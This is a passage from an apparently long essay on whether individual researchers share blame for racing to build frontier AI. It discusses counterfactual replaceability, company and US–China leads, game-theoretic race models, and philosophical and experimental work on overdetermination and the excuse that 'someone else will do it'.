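The counterfactual difference, D = C − rC′, depends heavily on the details. Contributions here are the number of days by which each person's work brings the next model forward. The numbers below are invented.

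Suppose that Ruth's work brings the model forward by 10 days. If she leaves, her employer has a 90% chance of finding a replacement, who would bring it forward by 8 days. The expected effect of her staying is therefore 10 − 0.9 × 8, or 2.8 days. A rare expert might bring the model forward by 60 days and have only a 50% chance of being replaced, by someone who would bring it forward by 20. The expected effect of the expert staying is 60 − 0.5 × 20, or 50 days.

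Suppose fifty people like Ruth leave. If they left one at a time, over several years, the company would lose 2.8 days per departure, or 140 in total. If they all left in the same week, the company couldn't find fifty good candidates at once and might fill only half the posts, with people worth 6 days each. It would then lose 7 days per departure, or 350 in total.

| Who leaves | Advance from their work (C) | Chance of replacement (r) | Advance from the replacement (C′) | Difference (D) |
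|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 days | 90% | 8 days | 2.8 days |
| A rare expert | 60 days | 50% | 20 days | 50 days |
| Fifty like Ruth, one at a time | 10 days each | 90% | 8 days each | 140 days in total |
| Fifty like Ruth, all at once | 10 days each | 50% | 6 days each | 350 days in total |

Adding up the days assumes that the fifty contributions don't overlap. The loss would be smaller if twenty of the fifty were solving the same problem, and larger if the remaining staff couldn't run the training without the fifty.

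Ruth's 2.8 days also matter, because at the rate in the example of the 365 researchers, they are worth more than 75,000 lives. But this assumes that a delay at her company delays the danger to the world, and whether it does depends on how far behind the other companies are.

### One company

If a company's rivals work independently of it, its departure can delay the world's most capable AI by at most its lead over the next company. So if the fifty resignations set Ruth's employer back by 350 days and its closest rival is three months behind, the delay is three months. If her employer isn't in the lead, there may be no delay.

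Frontier AI developers have only short leads over one another. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Dario Amodei put off an early stage of training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, and called the delay substantial because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes him as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos.

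Outside measurements also put the companies close together. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra led in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. These scores cover only public models, and Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so outsiders could be wrong about who is ahead.

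The companies also don't work independently. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". When one developer shows that a method works, the others know what to try and investors know what to pay for. A rival that matches the leader's result three months later might have taken a year without a leader to follow. But a company that closes leaves its customers, chips and staff to its rivals. The lead is therefore only a rough guide to how much time the world would gain if the leader stopped.

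Even a few months may be worth having. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. One company's withdrawal would probably provide only part of that time. But if METR is right about the speed-up and it applies across the industry, a three-month lead now represents about as much progress as a six-month lead did before October 2025.

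So a company can be easier to replace than its best researchers. Ruth's employer might struggle for a year if it lost its fifty best people, but its customers could buy a similar model from another company.

### One country

Amodei said the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates it at about 6.5 months (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said the model had cut the gap from months to weeks (The Korea Times, *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei's estimate, and that China is especially far behind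 in its ability to push the frontier much further (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Mowshowitz distinguishes between a country that is six months behind the leader because it would have reached the same point by itself six months later and one that is six months behind because it is good at following. The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese developers. It calculates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers make up roughly half of it by distilling American models. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation, and China's government rejects such accusations.

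If the estimate is about right, Chinese developers could still catch up with today's American models soon after an American halt, but after that they would have nobody ahead of them to copy and would have to rely on their own ideas and chips. The Soviet bomb similarly came sooner because the Americans had built one first.

China's shortage of chips is severe. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, that is only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Electricity isn't the main obstacle. Nvidia's latest chips do about two and a half times as much work with the same power, and Epoch AI estimates the gap in usable high-bandwidth memory, which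 advanced AI chips need, at 73 to 1 in 2026. It expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 to 1 by 2028, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow.

Chinese developers have made up some of the difference with foreign chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that computing power rented abroad accounts for nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips for another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for much of this rented computing power. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that the company would train its models more slowly. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

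Smaller companies have more to lose. Unnamed insiders told Reuters that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Its Kimi K4 model might not arrive until the middle of 2027. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had already fallen behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

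These companies may find other ways to get chips, and DeepSeek has trained powerful models with a fraction of the computing power its American rivals use. Even so, their own forecasts don't fit the claim that China would build the same AI just as soon. An American halt that left Chinese companies free to buy Nvidia's chips might delay the frontier by only a little more than the current gap. If the chip controls stayed in place, the delay would probably be longer, though nobody can say by how much.

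Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that AI researchers still mostly move from China to the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese AI companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. If a halt led American companies to stop hiring, some of these researchers might return to China and strengthen the companies that the United States wants to stay ahead of.

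### Technologies that people held back

"Someone else will do it" is true only if someone else wants to, and it has not yet been true of human reproductive cloning. In 1996 scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and in 2018 a team in China announced that it had cloned two monkeys by a related method. A company, Clonaid, claimed in 2002 to have cloned a human baby but never produced any proof, and thirty years after Dolly nobody has credibly claimed to have done it.

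Several things made this restraint easy. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried the method on people could expect miscarriages and sick babies. Couples who wanted children had other options, including IVF and donated eggs or sperm. Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, and a doctor who broke the law would need a clinic, a woman willing to carry the child and some way to keep the baby secret. Governments also didn't fear that cloning would give a rival a military advantage.

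Even when one person ignores the rules, the forbidden practice may not spread. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no wave of imitators followed. A single violation can do more harm in AI, because one developer that releases a dangerous model for anyone to download can give millions of people access to it.

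Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI, since governments thought they might need them. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banning the weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The worse actor carried on, as defenders of weapons research would have predicted. But the United States could give up biological weapons without leaving itself defenceless, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Most other countries never built biological weapons.

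The demand for AI is far stronger than the demand for cloned babies or germ weapons ever was, so no restraint on AI could rely on a lack of interest. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for China's largest. But frontier training is hard to hide, a feature that helped with restraining cloning and that biological weapons lacked. Epoch AI based its estimate of Horinger's computing power partly on satellite pictures of the cooling equipment, whereas the Soviet Union kept much of its germ weapons programme inside ordinary-looking laboratories for almost two decades.

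## Does competition force developers to race?

The United States could give up germ weapons by itself because it still had nuclear ones. AI companies often argue that they have nothing comparable to fall back on, so a developer that slows down alone will lose. That argument assumes the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this assumption.

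### One pair of companies, two games

Researchers at RAND developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells the story behind the name, in which the authorities have caught two partners in crime. Each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

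Suppose Ruth's employer and one rival must each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 6. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns nothing. If both race, each earns 4. Racing can also lead to a disaster that would cost each company 20, whichever caused it. Each company that races adds five percentage points to the chance of disaster, which lowers each company's average result by 1. In the table, the first number in each pair is the average result for Ruth's employer and the second is the rival's.

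| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's employer holds back | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| Ruth's employer races | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, Ruth's employer gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If the rival races, her employer gets 2 by racing and −1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the rival is in the same position. So both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 6 if both had held back.

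Now suppose the next generation of models is more dangerous, and each company that races adds 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The earnings are the same as before, but each company that races now lowers the expected payoff of both companies by 3.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's employer holds back | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| Ruth's employer races | 5, −3 | −2, −2 |

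This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or either can catch a hare alone. If the rival holds back, Ruth's employer now prefers to hold back too, because 6 is better than 5. If the rival races, it still prefers to race, because −2 is better than −3. Each company prefers to hold back as long as it can trust the other to do the same.

With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when each racing company adds more than 10 points of risk. Above 20 points, a company does better by holding back even if its rival races. At 25 points, for example, Ruth's employer would get −6 if it raced alongside the rival and −5 if it held back.

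The thresholds also depend on how bad the disaster would be. If each company lost 200 instead of 20, they would fall to 1 and 2 points. A company whose leaders think the danger is small can therefore consistently say that competition leaves it no good alternative to racing. Leaders who think their product might kill everyone, including themselves, would find that much harder to say consistently.

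### Trading safety for speed

Real companies can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a contest between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

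A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With n teams, they all settle on the same level of safety:

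s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. With two teams, and μ and enmity both at 1, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. At that level, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But it wins half the time, and when it does, its AI is one point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. Neither team can do better by being slightly more or less careful.

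With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it suffers less often from its own carelessness. Cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as before, so all five keep cutting until s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The newcomers are no more reckless by nature than the original two.

The danger usually rises further when teams know how capable their rivals are. The leader then knows exactly how much safety it can afford, which is its lead over the second team divided by e. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

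| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Everyone's capability is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely if neither knows anything about the other's progress, but much of the danger remains if each can see how the other is doing. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams.

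Later work qualifies the point about information. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that companies compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. If a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, making everyone's capabilities public is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own. Otherwise, it is safer. Frontier developers are usually only months apart, so learning about one another may often lead them to cut corners.

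A company that has fallen behind may also have less to lose by being careless. In a game that researchers use to study AI races, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round, and unsafe development always earns more in that round. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe choices add to the risk of a setback at the end, but the setback can hit only the winner, or both companies if they tie. A company that finishes behind keeps what it has earned, however careless it was. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind took more risks.

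Two companies that always choose safety in this game end with an average of 59 points each. Two that never choose safety end with 68 points each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. So racing makes both worse off only if the chance of a setback is above about 13%. But human extinction, unlike this setback, would also harm the company that came second.

A different limitation of *Racing to the Precipice* is that, at the highest level of enmity it considers, its model treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a rival. Some officials might rank them that way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". But anyone who thinks extinction would be much worse than losing needs a different model.

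### Does holding back make anyone safer?

Several recent papers model races in which a disaster can be worse than losing, and they reach very different conclusions. They are mostly about countries, though the same reasoning can apply to companies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. If neither country races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. They then change three of these numbers:

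- They lower the result of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI, and leaves less time for safety research.
- They lower the result of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, who could steal its model or sabotage its data centres.
- They raise the result of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could also share safety research and check that neither is cheating.

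The result is a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already reached the same conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* with a shorter argument. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, a race to build it is also likely to provoke a war.

The numbers in *Against racing to AGI* only rank the outcomes, so the tables illustrate the argument without proving it. A reader who doubts that rivals could steal a model will restore the payoff of 4. Even in the final table, a country whose rival races does better by racing (1) than by holding back (0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no country is ever in that situation, partly because its own choice affects what the rival does.

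Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a country's own interest. In their model, each of two countries either races or pauses. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing has none. Pausing reduces a country's chance of winning but doesn't eliminate it. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1.

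For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds for how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. Below a ratio of about 0.76, racing is always better. Between 0.76 and about 2.16, the countries are in a stag hunt, where each should pause only if the other does. Above 2.16, each should pause even if the other races. A government that thought human extinction was even three times as bad as winning would be good should therefore pause on its own.

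If one country is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the country behind still prefers to race. The model also depends on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and new safety institutes as signs that concern is growing, but these are weak evidence of what a president would do. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

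*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using a model first published in December 2025. Tan compares launching AGI with letting a rival launch it. Suppose that launching costs 10, and that a working AGI is worth 20 to whoever launches first and nothing to the other side. Suppose also that the AGI has a 20% chance of going wrong, in which case each side loses 100.

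Launching is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −14. Letting the rival launch is worth −20, because the side that waits faces the same risk of disaster and gets no prize. So a rational player launches, even though it expects a net loss. If the disaster would do 1,000 in harm to each side, launching is worth −194 and waiting is worth −200. The gap is still 6, because the expected harm from the disaster is the same either way and cancels out, however large it is.

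Tan calls the range of cases in which players launch at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. In this example, a player without a rival would launch only if the prize were worth more than 37.5, or more than 262.5 if the disaster caused a loss of 1,000. With a rival, any prize above 12.5 is enough in both cases. A player that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's becomes even more eager to launch first as the potential disaster gets worse.

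The crucial difference between the two models is whether holding back lowers the chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a country that pauses might win and keep everyone safe. In Tan's comparison, somebody launches at that moment and the chance of disaster is the same whoever it is, so holding back can only change who gets the prize. The size of the prize can't explain why the models' results differ, because both allow the winner to take everything, and in both a disaster hurts the loser as much as the winner.

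The same assumption would change the second table for Ruth's employer. In that table, each company that races adds 15 points of risk. Suppose instead that one racing company adds 15 points and a second adds nothing. If the rival races, her employer gets 4 − 3 by racing and 0 − 3 by holding back. Racing is better by 4 however bad the disaster would be, because the risk is the same either way.

Tan's assumption is reasonable if a rival has an equally dangerous system ready and will launch it today. It is much less reasonable if the rival is months away, might use the time to make its system safer, or is hurrying only because it expects to be beaten. Tan says the model describes a race already under way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, considers players who can still decide whether to start one. According to Tan, the paper finds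 that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work but doesn't rule out other measures. If the winner in the example had to give the loser 40% of the prize, launching would be worth −20.4 and waiting would be worth −13.6, so nobody would hurry to be first. Governments could also make developers deposit a large sum that they would lose if they launched without an independent safety certificate.

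The timing of a pause may also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once AI gets ahead of safety research, and the risk grows with the gap. When the companies are equally advanced, both pause if this gap is still small but race if it is large. Even very fast safety research doesn't eliminate racing at large gaps. One likely reason is that when the gap is already wide, each further step adds less new risk, while a pause would have to last longer to close it. If so, developers who wait until the danger is obvious before pausing may by then prefer to race.

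### How belief in a race can start one

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, but in the stag hunt the better choice depends on what Ruth's employer expects its rival to do. With the numbers in the second table, holding back is better if Ruth's employer thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the rival will hold back too. Suppose each company puts that chance at 60%. Both hold back and get 6. Then speeches and articles about the other's ambitions lower each company's estimate to 40%. Both now race and get −2, and each can cite the other's racing as proof that the speeches were right.

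Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in this way. When a country races, it also gives its rival a stronger reason to race than speeches do.

Rendall and colleagues argue that this danger is real between the United States and China. They describe three risks of a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war (possibly nuclear), or humanity might lose control of the AI. They don't use a formal model, so they can't say how large each risk is. But a country that started racing out of fear of China would face all three, even if China had not been racing.

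They think it is far from clear that China is racing. In public, at least, its government doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States also allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute, which opposes a moratorium, has pointed to Alibaba's plan for reaching superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. That is some evidence of a race, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government shares the company's goal.

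The idea of a race with China comes mainly from the American side. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that people and organisations linked to the United States had almost entirely constructed and promoted the idea that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying came from the technology industry.

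AI companies can benefit from the belief that competition forces them to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI argued against some copyright rules by saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. They also report that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. The executives may be sincere. Rendall and colleagues accept that some people who promote the idea sincerely believe it, but they compare the industry with earlier groups that had privileged information, gained from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats.

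Warning people about a real race isn't wrong, but people who spread the belief that one is happening are responsible for how well they checked it and for the effects they could foresee. Governments and company leaders bear the most responsibility because they have the best information and the largest audiences, and because rivals treat their words as evidence of what they plan to do. They can't fairly spend years telling a rival that a race is on and then treat the rival's response as something they had no part in causing. A leader who says that a rival is racing can give it a reason to stop by adding "we will slow down if they do", but without that offer the statement gives the rival a reason to speed up.

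Ruth bears much less responsibility if she repeats what her chief executive says, but she still bears some. If she tells new recruits that the company has no choice because of China, she should have better evidence than Arthur Compton had about German physicists in 1942.

### An employee is not a player

The players in these models are companies or countries, not individuals like Ruth. In the first table, if her employer held back while a rival raced, its result would fall from 2 to −1, but the chance of disaster would also fall from 10% to 5%. The company alone would bear the loss of earnings, while everyone the disaster might hurt would benefit from the lower risk. Both tables leave out the effects on those other people.

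So even if competition makes racing the best choice for the company, it may not be the best choice for Ruth. She receives only her pay and any shares, and she has no general duty to maximise the company's earnings. If she is easy to replace, her resignation won't make the company lose the race, so she can't justify staying by arguing that whoever stops loses. If she is so hard to replace that the company would fall behind without her, her leaving might harm the company and make the world safer.

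It might also do nothing for the world, or make it more dangerous. If Tan's assumption holds and the rival is about to launch an equally dangerous system, slowing Ruth's employer won't prevent the disaster. If the rival is more careless, the delay could make a disaster more likely. In both cases, Ruth's decision depends on facts about the rival's system and plans, and she can't establish those facts by saying that her company is in a race.

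Roussel and colleagues admit that treating a country as a single rational player leaves out the "nested games" inside it. An American president faces an election every four years, and what helps a party win may be bad for the country in the long run. Similarly, a chief executive who needs to impress investors this year may choose to race even when the company would do better by holding back. A developer can therefore race because it suits the people in charge, even when competition doesn't force it to.

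But this also means employees can affect the company's choice without being players themselves. The two tables for Ruth's employer differ only in how much risk each racing company adds. If Ruth helps show that the figure is 15 points and not 5, and both companies accept her evidence, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. She could also correct a false belief that the rival is about to launch, or press her employer to make a conditional promise to slow down. A chief executive has less reason to talk as though someone else had chosen the company's position, because deciding whether the company races is part of the job.

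## Do replaceability and pressure lessen blame?

Suppose Ruth is right that her employer would replace her within a month with someone just as careful, and that the model would come out on the same day either way. Suppose also that building it is wrong, since otherwise she needs no excuse. She may still hope that people will blame her less because she couldn't have changed the result, or because refusing would have required too great a sacrifice.

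### Jones and Black

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for an act they couldn't have avoided. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it, but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black waits to see what Jones decides, ready to take control of Jones's brain if Jones is about to choose differently. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wanted, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems as responsible as if Black had never existed.

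The main objection, which Cohen explains in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, concerns how Black knows when to step in. He needs an early sign, such as a furrowed brow, of what Jones will decide. If the sign is infallible, earlier causes must already have settled the decision, and anyone who thinks such causes rule out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign can be wrong, Jones could still have decided otherwise, so he had an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have built more complicated cases to escape this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of them works.

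Ruth's responsibility doesn't depend on which side is right, because she has the alternative that Jones lacked. If she decides to resign, nobody will take over her brain to stop her. Both sides can therefore hold her as responsible for designing the training run as anyone is for an ordinary decision.

But Ruth can't change the result. In 1978, Peter van Inwagen defended the principle that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it. On that principle, Ruth is responsible for her work but not for the model's existence or anything the model does.

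Frankfurt thought that a lack of alternatives excuses people only if it is the whole reason they acted. Something similar seems true of being replaceable. Hardly anyone takes a job because somebody else would take it. Ruth took hers for the salary and the interesting problems, and her 200 possible replacements only removed a reason to turn it down.

### One cup, two poisoners

Two nephews, unaware of each other, each put a fatal dose of poison in their uncle's tea, and he drinks it and dies. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same result. Each nephew can truthfully say that his uncle would have died anyway, but, as with Parfit's two gunmen, it would be absurd to excuse them both.

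Ruth's excuse is weaker than the nephews'. Suppose the second nephew waits in the hall with his poison, sees the first one pour, and goes home. The uncle would still have died whatever the first nephew did, but now only the first nephew's poison is in the cup. Ruth is in the first nephew's position, because her possible replacements have not yet acted.

Many philosophers explain blame by quality of will, which is roughly how much a person cares about others. P. F. Strawson made the idea influential in 1962. He pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it out of contempt or while trying to help you, but you resent only the contempt. On this view, the first nephew is to blame because he wanted his uncle dead, and the man in the hall doesn't make him any less to blame.

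But the man in the hall wanted the uncle dead too, and he didn't kill anyone. In *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023) therefore consider both how much people care and what their lack of care causes. In their example, Suzy breaks an elderly couple's window to upset them, and Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. Suzy's ill will counts as a cause because it passes two tests. First, an unbroken chain of events connects it to the broken window, while Billy's ill will has no such connection because he walked away. Second, it makes the breakage more secure, in the sense Gunnemyr used in his earlier work. Both Suzy and Billy would have to change for the window to survive, but if Suzy had cared about the couple, only Billy would have to. So she is to blame for the broken window even though it would have broken without her.

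The second test works only if Billy's change of heart counts as a real possibility. Gunnemyr and Touborg treat a change of heart as a real possibility for everyone involved who cares too little, and another of their examples shows why. Ann, Beth and Claire all use a cheap, toxic paint on their boats, and it destroys a lake's ecosystem. The lake would have survived if two of them had switched paints, but not if only one had. If Ann could treat the other women's indifference as fixed, so could Beth and Claire, and all three would escape blame.

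Some facts really are fixed. In a third story, Suzy sends a trolley down the left-hand track because she believes five people are tied to it. They are actually tied up past the point where the two tracks rejoin, so the trolley would have hit them either way. Suzy is to blame for trying to kill them, but not for their deaths. Ruth is more like Ann than Suzy, since the project would carry on without her only because other people chose to work on it, and they could refuse too. Her position would be much like Suzy's if technology flowed like a stream into a valley, as the founders of Mechanize claim.

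Ruth's best reply is that she does care. Gunnemyr and Touborg leave open what counts as caring too little, but it is hard to accuse her of indifference if she has found out how quickly her employer fills vacancies, would resign if that would delay the model, and spends her evenings campaigning for a joint halt. A colleague who, like Christensen's official, has never checked the facts is easier to blame, even if the two do identical work. Being replaceable can therefore lessen blame, but only for someone whose behaviour shows that she would act differently if she were not replaceable. Kutz would still hold her accountable for joining in.

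Blame also depends on what people know. Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post, quoted in Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), that many at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well. Researchers who understood the danger have to explain why they went on building, while those who did not can say they never thought it through, though that failure may itself show a lack of care.

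### Mice, money and the replacement excuse

Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, went to prison for helping to hide the energy company's huge losses. He later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Economists have tested how often people act on the excuse he rejected.

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people money to let a laboratory gas a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video of the process. Of the 124 who decided alone, 46% accepted the death of their mouse for €10 or less, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Another 72 people met in pairs of one buyer and one seller. The seller had charge of a mouse, and the two could share €20 if they agreed to let it die. Of the sellers, 72% were willing to make such a deal. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the figure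 was 76%.

The study doesn't cleanly test the replacement excuse. A seller paired with one buyer can save the mouse by refusing, so she can't say that someone else will kill it. Haggling over a price, or sharing the guilt with a buyer, might also explain the difference between people in the markets and those deciding alone. That difference may not be real. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) points out that people in the markets could trade repeatedly, while those deciding alone chose once. When other economists let both groups repeat their decisions, the gap disappeared. *Morals and Markets*, as quoted in *Markets Tempt*, also reports that 27.1% of a group deciding alone wouldn't let their mouse die even for €50, the highest price on offer.

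*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports a better test, in which 124 people decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. Of these, 46% took the money. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others would do. If one or more members of a group took the money, all eight of its mice would die. In the groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and the mice died in all 16 groups.

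A participant who cares only about results should take the money if the harm, multiplied by the chance that refusing would prevent it, matters less to him than €10. Falk and colleagues estimated that participants on average valued the lives of eight mice at about €71. At that valuation, he would take the money if he thought there was less than about a 14% chance that the other seven would all refuse. Participants behaved roughly this way, since those who thought they were less likely to make a difference were more likely to take the money. But about 18% of those certain they made no difference still refused.

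The same calculation as in Kagan's chicken example can show that Ruth should refuse, even if refusing would probably change nothing. The excuse looks good in the experiment partly because only mice and €10 are at stake.

It also shows how the excuse can become truer as more people use it, as it might among Ruth's possible successors. Falk and colleagues found this when they repeated the experiment with 481 people, who could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. When the groups played again after learning that their donation had failed, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed among people deciding alone.

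In a third version, the eight group members chose in turn and could see what the earlier ones had done. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, about 95% of those who followed kept their money. In the first round, 43.3% of the people who chose first kept the money, about the same as people deciding alone. In the second round, 76.7% did. By then, those who had tried to set an example by giving up the money had usually seen a later member keep it and cancel the donation.

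People may use the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway without believing that it makes their behaviour acceptable. Ziegler and colleagues ran markets of five buyers and five sellers in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, 16% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. When any one trader could supply the whole market, so that nobody's restraint reduced the total harm, 83% tried. Yet participants judged trading about equally inappropriate in both markets.

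Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) by varying whether someone else could take a selfish action if the first person declined. People didn't use the excuse when a social norm marked the action as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more willing to be selfish if someone else could be selfish in their place. This may matter for AI, where capability research has long brought prestige instead of disapproval. If it began to meet disapproval, "someone else will do it" might persuade fewer researchers, even if it were still true.

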